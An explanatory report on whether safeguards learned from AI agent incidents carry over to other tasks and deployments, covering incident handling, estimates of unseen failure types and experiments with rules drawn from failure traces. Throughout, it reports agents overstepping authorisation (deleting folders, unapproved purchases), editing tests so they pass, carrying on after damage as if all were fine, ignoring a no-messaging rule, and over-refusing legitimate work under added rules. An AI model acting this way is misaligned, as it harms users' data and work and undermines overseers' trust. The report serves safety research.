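# Whether safeguards learned from AI agent incidents generalise to other deployments

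## What it means to learn a safeguard from an incident

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools, such as a command line, a web browser or a database. People give agents work like writing software, sorting files and filing expenses. Occasionally an agent deletes, sends or changes something that its user never authorised. Such an event is an incident, whether it happens in real use or in testing. The developer or operator usually responds with an incident-driven safeguard, which is a protection built from the details of what happened.

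Incidents are becoming more frequent. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) catalogues 199 of them, including 13 without an attacker from 2025 and 77 from the first ten months of 2026. How much developers can learn from these incidents depends on how well the resulting safeguards work on the next task, for another organisation's agents, or against a failure that nobody has yet seen.

### Agents and their deployments

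Anthropic's guide *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes an agent's work as a loop. The model plans a step, takes it, observes the result and adjusts, until it finishes the task or needs a person's decision. A harness is the software around the model that passes it instructions, carries out its commands and applies any checks. The tools determine what the agent can do, and the environment determines which files and systems it can reach. A deployment is one agent in one such setting, together with its permissions and users. Anthropic points out that the same agent can reach different data on a company laptop than on a personal phone, and that the stakes differ too.

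The same model can behave very differently in different settings. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 500 harmless requests, such as tidying a folder, and counted the runs in which an agent went beyond what the user had authorised. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code and in 1.1% in OpenHands, whose harness pauses for confirmation before continuing. OpenHands still completed slightly more of the tasks, although its figures leave out runs that timed out.

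Instructions also affect the rate. On 76 paired scenarios in Claude Code, the same model's rate rose from 3.9% to 15.8% when the researchers removed a passage stating what the user had authorised. The size of that effect is less certain than the gap between products. When Qu and colleagues also varied other features of the scenarios, the effect for another model, GLM-4.6, shrank from 17.1 percentage points to 2.6.

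During a long task, an agent can lose an instruction when its harness condenses the session history to fit the model's working memory. This rarely happens in short tasks. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes an agent that deleted the emails of a safety director at Meta. She attributed the deletions to the loss of her instruction to wait for approval. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) found 28 cases of instructions lost this way among 290 public reports of agents misusing files. They also compared the protections in six popular harnesses. Some run commands by default in a sandbox, which limits the files a command can touch. Others require the user to turn the sandbox on, and one has no sandbox.

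Some changes of setting make little difference. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) reports 60,112 evaluations of six models, run directly and inside three harness designs. Two designs moved the average safety score by less than one point. The third, which splits a question among several copies of the model, lowered it by 7.3 points and often removed the answer options from multiple-choice questions. Its effect also varied by model. On a test of sycophancy, Claude Opus 4.6 lost 16.8 points and Llama 4 gained 18.8, so nobody could have predicted from one model's result which way the other would move. Most of these tests scored answers to questions, so they bear less directly on deleted files than the work of Qu and colleagues does.

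### From incident to safeguard

In an invented case, an architecture firm runs an agent on its file server, and an employee asks it to clear out the old drafts of a bridge design. Discarded sketches are in a folder called `bridge-drafts`. The current drawings are in another called `bridge`, which nobody has opened for a month. The agent runs `rm -rf /projects/bridge`, which deletes the `bridge` folder and everything in it without asking for confirmation, and reports that it has finished. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* has a category for such mistakes, "wrong target", with 25 entries.

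The firm's next steps resemble incident handling in computer security. In revised guidance, the US standards agency NIST (2025) describes a cycle of detection, response and recovery, with an organisation applying the lessons to the rest of its security work.

Someone has to notice an incident before anyone can learn from it, and the agent's own report is a poor guide. In 68% of the cases where Zhong and colleagues could establish the agent's reaction, it carried on as though nothing had gone wrong. Users noticed immediately in 83% of the cases where their awareness was known, though people who never notice a loss seldom report one. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* recommends automated systems that track an agent's actions as they happen and then halt it or call a person. It recommends stronger detection when the stakes are high, the action can't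 be undone, or the agent has wide freedom to choose its tools.

The firm then contains the damage by stopping the agent, withdrawing its access to the server and looking for a backup, which may not exist. In 40% of the reports where Zhong and colleagues could judge recovery, some or all of the data was permanently lost.

Finding the cause takes longer. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) distinguishes system factors, such as training and harness design; contextual factors, such as the task and the tools; and cognitive errors, which are visible flaws in how an agent takes in information, interprets it, decides or acts. All three could apply to the bridge incident. Training may have rewarded the agent for finishing tasks over asking questions. The folder names were confusing, and the agent had permission to delete anything. The agent treated a month without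 activity as a sign that the folder was obsolete. To choose among these explanations, an investigator needs the prompts, the agent's written reasoning, its tool calls and the exact versions of the model and harness.

The diagnosis shapes the safeguard, which can take five forms:

- A rule forbids an action or makes it conditional on approval. A rule that the harness applies while the agent runs is a guardrail.
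- A test puts the agent in a comparable situation before release. It blocks nothing by itself, but it gives the developer grounds to hold the agent back.
- A monitor is a system that reads the agent's actions or reasoning and flags or stops suspect behaviour.
- Further training changes the model, so that it asks, for example, when two folders have similar names.
- A limit on access removes the means, such as permission to delete anything under `/projects`.

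Finally, the firm tests the safeguard and, if satisfied, lets the agent resume work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company followed this order with a long-running model. OpenAI paused internal access, replayed earlier failures with new safeguards in place, and then restored limited access. In *AIR*, Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026) automate much of the cycle, including writing the new rule.

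### Four distances from the incident

Whether the firm should be satisfied depends on which cases it tried. The case closest to the incident is a repeat with the same request, folders and agent. The firm can test this case by replaying the incident, but the result can mislead because agents behave differently from run to run. OpenAI notes that its own replays were not guaranteed to reproduce the original misbehaviour. If the agent deletes `bridge` in one run out of five without a safeguard, a single replay has an 80% chance of showing no deletion, and it would take 14 replays to bring the chance of seeing no deletions below 5%. The firm should therefore replay the incident both with and without the safeguard.

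Near transfer means protection against the same failure type on a new task in the same deployment. A failure type is a class of failures that share a mechanism. Here, the agent might be asked to archive finished invoices and erase the current year's instead. Testing near transfer requires new tasks that keep the mechanism but change its surroundings. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) constructs such "sibling tasks" by keeping the suspected trigger while varying the subject, the data or the output format. It attributes an error to the agent's general behaviour if the error returns in at least two thirds of three or more siblings, and treats it as peculiar to the original task if it returns in none. The method was designed to diagnose failures, but a developer can also use it to judge a safeguard by running the siblings with the safeguard on and off, provided that the siblings were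 held out, meaning that nobody consulted them while building the safeguard.

Cross-deployment transfer means that a safeguard protects against the same failure type in another deployment, such as a law firm whose agent uses a different model and deletes files through a cloud-storage service. To test for transfer, the developer has to install the safeguard there and run equivalent tasks. Given the spread that Qu and colleagues found for a single model, good results at the architecture firm cannot replace this test.

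A safeguard generalises farthest when it prevents a new type of failure, such as an agent emailing confidential drawings to the wrong client. To test for this, the developer must withhold a whole class of failures while designing the safeguard, since withholding only a few cases would still reveal the mechanism. The test can only approximate an unforeseen failure, because whoever withholds the class already knows it exists.

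Passing a repeat test is weak evidence that a safeguard will work at the other distances, because a single event fits many explanations. The agent ran a particular command on a particular folder, on a Tuesday, after a vague request, with permission to delete anything. A repeat test holds all of these details fixed, so a safeguard tied to any of them will pass, including a ban on deletions on Tuesdays. A developer has to vary the details to find out which ones the protection depends on. The repeat test is still worth running because it can reveal a safeguard that fails even in the easiest case.

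### Five ways to protect a folder

The architecture firm could choose a safeguard of almost any breadth. The table sets out five.

| Safeguard | Repeat | Near transfer | Cross-deployment transfer | New failure type | Legitimate work it obstructs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban `rm -rf` on `/projects/bridge` | Only if the agent uses the same command | No | No | No | Almost none |
| Ban `rm -rf` on every folder | Only if the agent uses the same command | Same condition | Only where agents use the same command line | No | Clearing temporary files and failed builds |
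| Require approval for any permanent deletion, by any route | Yes, if the user understands the request | Same condition | Yes, once adapted to the local tools | No | Every clean-up waits for a person |
| Let the agent change only the folder that the user names | Yes, if the user names `bridge-drafts` | Yes, except inside the named folder | Where the system can enforce the boundary | Some, such as damaged settings elsewhere | Installing software; work that spans folders |
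| Make every deletion reversible | Yes, by restoring the files | Yes | Where the system can hold deletions back | Some: deletions from unfamiliar causes, but no leaks | Freeing disk space; erasing private data for good |

The command bans soon fail because a command is only one way to produce an effect. An agent can delete a folder with `find -delete` or a line of Python, and the next task may call for a script. Filters that checked a command's text but not its effect contributed to 52 of the reports that Zhong and colleagues studied.

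A rule about deletion by any route must first define deletion. The rule in *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (2026) covers emptying a file to zero bytes and deletions buried in a chain of commands, but not moving a file or deletion commands that merely appear in documentation. Replacing a file's contents falls under a separate rule. A firm that copied only the deletion rule would therefore miss harmful writes, which were more common than harmful deletions in the data of Zhong and colleagues (44% versus 39%). Human approval has a different weakness, because the person sees a command and has to guess its consequences. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* reports that its approval check cannot infer which files a shell command will delete.

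Confining the agent to one folder would address much of the recorded damage, since 42% of the harm in the same data fell outside the user's project. But it would not prevent damage inside that folder, and ordinary work often requires access outside it, because programs read settings and install components elsewhere on the machine.

Unlike the other options, reversibility works without anyone recognising the mistake beforehand. Zhong and colleagues built a filesystem that holds every change back until the user accepts it. On 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage in 8, and in the other 3 the changes stayed pending for the user to reject. The same mechanism would restore a folder lost to a misread request, a misplaced quotation mark or a malicious software package, so long as the user checks the changes before accepting them. It cannot undo the leak of a password.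 *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025), which reports a 14.5% performance overhead for its own rollback system, similarly notes that restoring local files does not unsend requests to outside services.

### Absent safeguards and safeguards that miss

Suppose that a year later the law firm loses a folder in the same way. Either the safeguard was not running there, or it was running and failed to stop the deletion. Only the second case is evidence against the safeguard's design. In the first case, the protection did not spread, whether because the law firm never heard of it, the vendor left it off by default or a user disabled it. Better defaults and shared information would address that, but redesigning the safeguard would not.

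Both kinds occur in the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking for approval. In 77, the agent reached files through the command line, where the harness's rules for its built-in tools did not apply. The categories overlap, and public complaints cannot show how common either problem is among all deployments.

One kind of failure can also lead to the other. A user of the coding tool Cursor turned off delete protection because it stopped the agent from clearing away duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. Over-refusal, in which an agent refuses or abandons legitimate work because of a safeguard, also tempts users to turn the safeguard off. The last column of the table is therefore relevant to whether a safeguard generalises, because users may switch off a broad protection in the deployments where it gets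 in the way most.

Users can also assume that a safeguard covers more than it does. Claude Code's rewind feature restores earlier versions of files, but according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) it does not track files that only shell commands have changed. If the architecture firm had relied on it, `rm -rf` could have erased drawings that the feature had never recorded, which would be a miss even though the feature worked as designed.

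Outsiders seldom see the records needed to tell whether a safeguard was missing or was in place but failed to catch the problem. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep the outputs of their guardrails and a log of changes to each version of the system. Public incident databases draw largely on news articles and voluntary submissions, which generally include neither.

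## What past incidents can say about failures not yet seen

A developer can write a test for a type of failure it already knows, but it can at best estimate how often types nobody has seen will turn up, without learning what they are. Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good devised the standard method for this kind of estimate during their wartime work on German ciphers. Ecologists face a similar problem when they want to know how many species their traps have missed.

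### The Good–Turing estimate

A developer can roughly estimate the chance that the next incident will be of a new type by sorting past incidents into types, then dividing the number of types seen exactly once by the total number of incidents. If the developer has recorded 200 incidents and 30 types have occurred only once, the estimate is 30/200, or 15%.

This method works because each incident can be treated as if it were the next one and compared with the other 199. For 30 of the 200 incidents, or 15%, none of the others is of the same type. The next incident should therefore be of a new type about 15% of the time.

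A list of 200 incidents gives only a rough estimate of the chance that the next one will be of a type not yet seen. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates an error bound that holds for any mix of types. With 95% confidence, the true chance is within 36 percentage points of the estimate for 200 incidents, and within about 5 points for 10,000. The bound covers the worst case, and the typical error is much smaller.

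*Replication of Agentic Security Events* has the counts needed to do the calculation for real agents. It sorts its 199 incidents by setting, such as coding or browsing, and by root cause, such as a wrong target. Of the 38 combinations that occur, 14 occur only once, so the estimate is 14/199, or 7%.

The Good–Toulmin estimator extends the idea to a batch of future incidents. For a batch as large as the first, the formula in *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (2026) takes the number of types seen once, subtracts the number seen twice, adds the number seen three times, and so on. With the same published counts, it predicts about 12 new combinations in the next 199 incidents.

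### What counts as a type

These figures depend on how finely the failures are divided. Grouping the same 199 incidents by root cause alone lowers the estimate to 0.5%, because only one of the nine causes has a single incident. Grouping them by setting alone lowers it to zero, because every setting has at least two incidents.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, sorted 695 incidents into 12 broad failure modes. Every mode occurs more than once, so the Good–Turing estimate is again zero. The researchers then checked 280 records that their search had passed over and found 23 more incidents, all of which fitted the existing modes. But one mode, "boundary violation", covers both an image tool that lightened a student's skin when she asked for a more professional headshot and a shopping agent that bought eggs when a journalist asked it to find cheap ones. A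 spending limit would have stopped the purchase but not the change to the student's skin.

*Agent Mesh* (2026) describes a log of 147 incidents but deliberately omits counts by type, arguing that they would measure the developers' labelling more than the system.

When judging safeguards, two incidents should count as the same type if the safeguard built after one would have stopped the other. By that standard, the 7% above is probably too low. It is based on counting 21 incidents in which coding agents acted on the wrong target as a single type, and one safeguard would be unlikely to stop them all.

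*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents 22 failures in one personal-assistant agent that runs about 40 scheduled jobs. Every automatic indicator stayed green during these failures. Wu's five broad classes of failure needed no change to cover the last nine incidents, but failures kept occurring at a roughly steady rate, each in a new form.

Wu also reviewed how the system's automatic checks had performed in 15 of the incidents. The checks that existed beforehand could not have fully prevented any of them, while the checks added afterwards would mostly or entirely block a repeat of 13. The first result is partly due to selection, because Wu studied only failures that had got past the checks. It is more informative that 12 of the 15 misses involved something no check had been meant to cover, so running the existing checks more carefully would not have caught them.

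### Heavy tails

How fast the unseen share shrinks depends on how incidents are distributed across types of failure. Suppose there are only 20 types, all equally common. After 200 incidents, the chance that the next one is of an unseen type is 0.95 to the power 200, or less than 1 in 28,000. A developer in this position could wait for each type to appear and then fix it.

The outlook is worse if the distribution has a heavy tail, which means a long list of rare types that together make up a substantial share. A common model assumes that the frequency of the k-th commonest type is proportional to k^(−a), where a is greater than 1. The unseen share then follows in three steps:

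1. After n incidents, a developer has probably seen a type if its expected count, which is proportional to n × k^(−a), is at least about 1. This holds for types up to a rank of roughly n^(1/a).
2. The types beyond any rank K have a combined share proportional to K^(−(a − 1)).
3. Putting n^(1/a) in place of K gives an unseen share proportional to n^(−(1 − 1/a)).

If the developer perfectly fixes every type of failure as soon as it appears, the unseen share is also the fraction of the original failure rate that remains. In this case, n has to include the incidents that earlier fixes prevented.

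| a | Unseen share falls as | Incidents needed to halve it | Incidents needed to cut it to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | n^(−2/3) | 2.8 times as many | 32 times |
| 2 | n^(−1/2) | 4 times | 100 times |
| 1.5 | n^(−1/3) | 8 times | 1,000 times |
| 1.2 | n^(−1/6) | 64 times | 1,000,000 times |

With a = 2, about 5% of new incidents would still be of unseen types after 200 incidents, 2.4% after 800 and 0.5% after 20,000. The published counts for agents are too small to determine a. However, a heavy tail makes the Good–Turing estimate more reliable. *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (2018) reports that the ratio of the estimate to the true value converges to 1 for power-law tails like this one, though not for every distribution.

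Philip Koopman, an engineer who works on self-driving car safety, argues in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) that developers who test cars on the road and fix each failure as it appears may never reach acceptable safety, because there are too many rare surprises. He calls this limit the heavy tail safety ceiling.

A hypothetical agent service runs 100,000 sessions a day and has 10,000 possible failure types, each of which occurs on average once in 10 million sessions. Together they cause about 100 failures a day, nearly all of different types. If the developer fixes all 100 perfectly, about 99 failures will still occur the next day. Halving the failure rate would take about ten weeks and 5,000 separate fixes. A company with the same failure types but only 100 sessions a day, learning only from its own incidents, would need about 190 years to do the same.

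Rare failures can come from combinations of ordinary things. Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, compares a pedestrian resting a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign with a road worker holding a stop sign on a loose pole. A car should go once the pedestrian has crossed, but it should wait for the worker to turn the sign around. People, poles and stop signs are all common in training data, and the difficulty lies in the combination. The deletion of the bridge drawings also came from a combination of ordinary circumstances, and an agent's environment contains a vast number of such combinations.

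Fixes can also fail, which complicates Koopman's argument. *The Fly-Fix-Fly Antipattern for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) adds that a developer who relies on fixing failures must show that it diagnosed each root cause correctly and introduced no new faults. The diagnosis is especially hard to confirm when the fix is retraining a model.

One objection is that people build most software by fixing failures as they appear. In the discussion of *What's Hard About Long Tails*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, a participant points out that the large technology companies release buggy software and fix it later. Another agrees, but replies that such software does not need to be highly reliable. Both points apply to agents. Fixing failures as they appear is a sensible plan for an agent that sometimes mislabels invoices, since each mistake does little harm and is easy to correct, but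 a poor one for a failure that must not happen even once.

The search for failures can also slow down so much that it never finishes. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) considers a weakness whose chance of discovery and repair declines over time. Developers will eventually repair it, with probability 1, if the chances in successive rounds add up to infinity. Suppose that from the second month on, the chance in month t is 1/t. These chances add up to infinity, and the weakness has a 1% chance of surviving 100 months. If the chance in month t is 1/t² instead, the sum is finite, and the weakness has a 50% chance of surviving forever.

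### Clean records and the rule of three

A developer that has tested an agent without seeing any failures has no failure types to count, but it can still put an upper limit on the failure rate. If each session fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n sessions without a failure is (1 − p)^n. This chance drops below 5% once p exceeds about 3/n. So n sessions without a failure put the failure rate below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

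After 3,000 sessions without a failure, an agent may still fail as often as once in 1,000 sessions. At 100,000 sessions a day, that would mean up to 100 failures a day. To lower that limit to one failure a day, the developer would need 300,000 sessions without a failure.

*Replication of Agentic Security Events* rebuilt 96 of its incidents as 108 offline tests and ran five current models on them. No model repeated the reported harm in 51 of the tests, but each of those had only 15 to 30 sessions, so harm rates of 11% to 20% remained possible.

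When the researchers looked into those 51 tests, they found that older or weaker models caused the harm in 23 of them, which suggests that current models no longer make some past mistakes. In another 16, the harm occurred after the researchers adjusted the test, for example by giving the agent more turns. A model's clean record is therefore weak evidence that a different model, or even the same model with more time, would avoid the harm.

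The rule also assumes the sessions are independent. If a developer's 3,000 sessions are 100 tasks run 30 times each, and the task largely determines whether the agent fails, the evidence is closer to 100 sessions than to 3,000, and the limit rises from 0.1% to 3%. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) gives this kind of clustering as one reason for not converting its test results into a deployment risk. The other reason is that its test suite has no known relation to the tasks users would set.

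A session may also look clean because the developer's checks missed a failure. If the checks catch half of all failures, the limit doubles to 6/n. If they don't cover a certain kind of failure, the record sets no limit on how often it occurs.

### Learning from near misses

Software testers have adapted the Good–Turing estimate to cases where nothing has gone wrong yet. Marcel Böhme developed the approach in *STADS* (2018) for fuzzers, which are programs that feed another program large numbers of generated inputs to see what happens. Böhme treats the distinct behaviours these inputs trigger as species. If 10 million inputs have triggered 50 behaviours exactly once each, the next input has about a 5 in a million chance of triggering something new. An undiscovered vulnerability would count as something new, so the chance that the next input exposes one should be no higher. *Assurances in Software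 Testing* (2018) describes how to project this risk forward, which helps a tester decide whether a longer run is worthwhile.

An agent developer could do something similar by counting harmless side effects, such as stray files or changed settings. If new kinds of side effect keep appearing in test sessions, harmful ones may well remain undiscovered. The comparison with fuzzing is limited because a fuzzer can try millions of inputs under conditions the tester controls, whereas an agent session can take hours and depends on what users ask for.

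The rule of three treats all clean sessions alike, although some came much closer to failure than others. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) account for this difference by estimating, for each query, the probability that a model's answer will show a particular unwanted behaviour. They then look at how the highest probability rises as the sample of queries grows, and extend the trend to larger samples.

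In this model, the negative logarithm of the highest probability that any query produces the behaviour shrinks by the same factor whenever the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a one in a million chance of producing the behaviour, and the riskiest of 1,000 a one in 10,000 chance. The logarithm has shrunk by a third, so if the trend continues, the riskiest of 10,000 queries will have a chance of about 1 in 460, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 1 in 60. A developer could forecast this risk without ever having observed the behaviour.

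Most of the tests concerned requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all sample sizes, 72% were that close, and about a third of forecasts were too low. The researchers also tried the method on multiple-choice questions about seeking power and resisting shutdown, while varying the model's general instructions. Those forecasts were off by 5 percentage points on average.

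*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses the risk of individual queries to calculate the chance that at least one of n future queries will exceed a chosen level of risk. If one query in 10,000 exceeds that level, the chance is 63% over 10,000 queries.

These forecasts are the most useful method here for a developer about to release a model to many more users. But Jones and colleagues never extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000, and they drew the test and deployment queries from the same source. They tested single answers, while an agent's mistake can build up over many steps. A developer also has to think of a behaviour, such as its agent deleting files outside the permitted folder, before it can forecast how often that behaviour will occur.

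### How agents depart from the assumptions

All of these methods assume that future failures will come from the same source as past ones. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, notes that any software update or change in a vehicle's surroundings may invalidate earlier experience. Agents change at least as readily, because a developer can replace the model and a user can connect a new tool at any time. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, incidents without an attacker made up 21% of the total in 2025 and 57% in the first ten months of 2026, so a plan for 2026 based on the 2025 mix would have focused mainly on attacks.

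The heavy-tail calculation also assumes that each fix removes a failure type for good. But a fix may move failures to a new type without reducing their number, as a ban on `rm -rf` can. Some fixes barely work. When the same researchers rebuilt an incident in which agents had coordinated on a shared message board, they tried a rule against messaging other agents. Of the 50 agents that lacked a key needed for their task, 39 posted on the board anyway.

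Some of the fixes in Wu's record were too narrow, and one did harm. Two days after a missing line of code was added to one script, the same line was missing from eight others. A helper meant to retry failed steps silently stopped twenty of the scripts that used it. Once lessons were turned into automatic scans of the whole codebase, Wu recorded no recurrences of those problems by the end of the study. That is encouraging for known failure mechanisms, although the study covered only eight weeks.

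Incident lists are also incomplete in ways that distort the counts. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) collected 487 records in *The Agent Incident Registry* but warn against using them to estimate failure rates, because nobody knows the total number of agent sessions they came from. One research website supplied 75 of the 336 records in their main group. Wang and colleagues found 30 incidents with "agent" in the title across two public repositories, and only six appeared in both.

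Reporting bias could push a Good–Turing estimate in either direction. Reporters may ignore familiar failures, such as another deleted database, which would make repeated types look rarer than they are and raise the estimate. Failures that nobody notices never enter the count, which could lower it. Those in Wu's system went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days. Broad labels also lower the estimate. Kumar and colleagues classed the trigger of 113 records as "other", which may conceal many types.

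A count of incidents also doesn't reflect how serious they are. In the example of 200 incidents, new types should account for 15% of later incidents. If a new type does ten times as much damage as a familiar one, because nobody has prepared for it, new types will account for 64% of the damage. *Scenario-Based Risk Certificates for Multi-Property Vulnerability Discovery in Parametric MDPs* (2026) accounts for severity by giving each requirement a weight, so an undiscovered breach of a safety requirement adds more to the risk score than an undiscovered performance problem.

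Someone still has to write the list of requirements, and *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* acknowledges that nothing can certify such a list as complete. Even if the architecture firm learned that 15% of its next incidents would be of new types, it would not know whether to expect a leaked drawing or an unauthorised payment.

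## Experiments on rules learned from past agent failures

Several experiments from 2026 measured how often a fix for one type of agent failure works on later tasks of the same type. The researchers turned recorded failures into rules, gave the rules to an agent and counted how often it still failed. In the most thorough experiment, the rules prevented more than half of the failures on new tasks, but they also led the agent to abandon legitimate work.

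### From a failure trace to a rule

*AGENTGUARD* (Dai and Wang, 2027) started from 642 recorded failures of coding agents. Each record, or trace, contains the user's instructions, the agent's messages and commands, and the results. The tasks were ordinary sequences of work on a software project, with one step planted to make the agent fail. The planted step might be an unsafe request, a reference to a command or file that did not exist, or an instruction too ambiguous to follow without asking a question.

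In the paper's worked example, a user asks an agent to fix a bug without changing the tests. The agent instead edits a test that fails because of the bug so that it passes, which leaves the bug in place with nothing to detect it. AgentGuard first summarises the trace of a run like this as a finding, which records the context, the action, the outcome, the supporting evidence and the stage of the work. It then turns the finding into a rule with five fields.

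| Field | Purpose | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| When | The conditions under which the rule applies | The task calls for a fix to the code, and a test exposes the bug |
| DoNot | The action to avoid | Editing the test to get past the failure |
| Unless | Any exception | The user has explicitly asked for a correction to the test |
| Instead | A safe way to carry on | Fix the code and run the test again |
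| ApplyAt | The stage of the work | Changing the project and checking the result |

Without the Unless field, the rule would stop an agent from correcting a faulty test. AgentGuard also removes project names, file paths and error messages from a rule if the rule would still apply in the same situations without them.

AgentGuard then merges overlapping rules, absorbing a specific rule into a general one only if the general rule covers the same cases without restricting any more legitimate work. Dai and Wang used this process to reduce 461 failure traces to 15 rules. One rule covers changes to tests, for example, and another covers recovery after a failed command. Before the agent uses a tool, it decides which of five kinds of work it is doing and loads the relevant rule. The rules are only instructions, so AgentGuard does not block any commands or change the agent's permissions.

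### Results on held-out tasks

Before writing any rules, Dai and Wang set aside 100 of their 382 tasks. They ran each one three times with the rules and three times without, for 600 runs in all. The agent was Claude Code with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. Three reviewers read every trace. They marked a run as abnormal if, for example, the agent went beyond the task, damaged the project or made a claim that its evidence did not support.

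| Outcome | Without rules | With rules |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal run | 69.0% | 26.7% |
| Correct response to the planted step | 25.0% | 62.7% |
| Completion of all legitimate work that was possible | 49.0% | 42.0% |
| Over-refusal | 0% | 19.3% |
| Full success | 21.7% | 35.0% |

A run counted as a full success only if the agent took no abnormal actions, responded correctly to the planted step and completed all the remaining legitimate work. The fall in abnormal runs is far too large to be due to chance (95% confidence interval 33 to 52 percentage points). The interval for the rise in full success is 5 to 22 points. The fall in completed work could be due to chance.

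Over-refusal partly explains why full success rose much less than abnormal runs fell. An agent could spot the planted problem, refuse that step and then drop the rest of the task, which was safe to finish. The reviewers judged the effect of the rules run by run and found that the rules made 129 of the 300 runs safer, 100 of them without hindering legitimate work. In 55 runs, the rules led the agent to leave legitimate work unfinished.

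The rules also left many failures unfixed, even though they drew on lessons from 461 failures and were tested on tasks from the same collection. Without the rules, 74 tasks went wrong. With them, 33 of those tasks (45%) still went wrong, as did 3 that had previously been fine. A forecast that treats every fix as perfect would be much too optimistic here.

The three reviewers could see from the traces which runs had used the rules, and this may have influenced their judgements. They agreed closely before discussing their differences, but they could still have shared a bias. Every run used the same model and the same code project, Click, a Python library for building command-line programs. Because every task contained a planted problem, the experiment can't show how often the rules would obstruct ordinary work.

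### Whether the content of the rules matters

AgentGuard compared 15 rules with none, but almost any set of rules might make an agent more careful. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrails Beat Guidance*, tested this possibility by giving Claude Code different rule files for 58 bug-fixing tasks. It solved 50.0% of them with no rules, and 63.8% with either a hand-written set of good practices or rules drawn at random from public projects. Rules meant for a different kind of programming did about as well as rules for the right kind.

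Even the benefit of having rules is uncertain. All seven rule files beat the run with no rules, but no single file's margin was statistically significant, and in a second experiment the agent solved 60.3% of the tasks with no rules. The researchers measured solved bugs rather than misbehaviour. Still, their result shows that AgentGuard's design needs a third set of runs, with 15 sensible rules not based on the recorded failures. Without those runs, nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the lessons and how much from a general reminder to take care.

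The form of a rule may matter more than its source. Zhang and colleagues removed rules one at a time from a set of 18. The three that clearly helped were all prohibitions, such as a ban on refactoring unrelated code, and the four that clearly hurt were all positive instructions, such as following the project's code style. This only weakly supports AgentGuard's use of a DoNot field, because the test covered 35 tasks and the pattern loses statistical significance under a stricter definition of helping and hurting.

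Rules drawn from failures do not always help. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested handwritten rules based on common failure patterns, such as an instruction to inspect the relevant files before acting, on its own benchmark. With the rules, the average rate across 11 kinds of misbehaviour rose from 12.8% to 13.0% in one harness and fell from 18.2% to 17.0% in another. In both, the agents more often failed to do what the user had asked. AgentGuard's rules specify more precisely when they apply and what the agent should do instead, which could explain their better result, but the models, tasks and measures also differed.

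The agents improved more when Do and colleagues gave them narrower tools, including one that can change only a single function in a file. A version that selected the relevant tools and rules for each task reduced misbehaviour by 52% in the first harness and 32% in the second, where agents could still make unrequested changes through the ordinary file editor or the command line.

A written rule is easier to copy to another deployment than a new tool, but different agents may respond to it differently. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested a rules file on four coding agents. Codex CLI's score on hidden tests fell by a third, while the other three agents' scores changed by less than 2.5 points. The study also included a gate that enforced the boundaries. It stopped all five attempts to cross them, but one agent made all five, so the result doesn't show how well the gate would work with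 the others.

### Rules that accumulate in daily use

Many software teams collect lessons in a file that their agents read at the start of each session. *Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* (Aggarwal and Farhady Ghalaty, 2026) describes one such file at Microsoft. When a human reviewer caught a mistake that could plausibly recur, an engineer added a rule against it. Over four weeks, the main list grew from 5 rules to 18.

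The team tracked nine kinds of mistake and found no recurrences in 74 "session-exposures". This evidence is weaker than that number suggests, because the team recorded only 11 sessions and counted each later session once for every rule already in place, whether or not the agent had an opportunity to make that mistake. Only four of the sessions were mainly for writing code. Even for the two oldest rules, which had ten later sessions each, finding no recurrences is compatible with a recurrence rate as high as 26%.

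Aggarwal and Farhady Ghalaty's study offers some evidence that lessons transfer within a company. Of 15 documented lessons, 4 carried over to another code repository, 3 to another tool and 2 to another kind of work, such as from writing code to reviewing it. However, the study had no control group, so the agents might have avoided some of the mistakes without the lessons.

In *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026) recorded 118 agent failures in a personal system for job applications, language study and paperwork, then replayed five of them with and without their fixes. The agent, Claude Sonnet 5.5, completed four of the five tasks. In three of those four, the old failure did not occur in any run, even without the fix. Replaying the tasks only with the fixes would not have shown this.

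The remaining failure was an out-of-date count in the documentation. It recurred in all three runs without its automatic check and in neither of the two completed runs with the check. The samples are tiny, and a replay can miss whatever triggered the original mistake. The original failures also came from different models. Even so, the results suggest that many old lessons may be unnecessary for a newer model, and that rules that are no longer useful can still interfere with its work. In seven of the 30 replays, the agent declined the task because of an existing rule about putting urgent deadlines first.

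### Rules written straight after an incident

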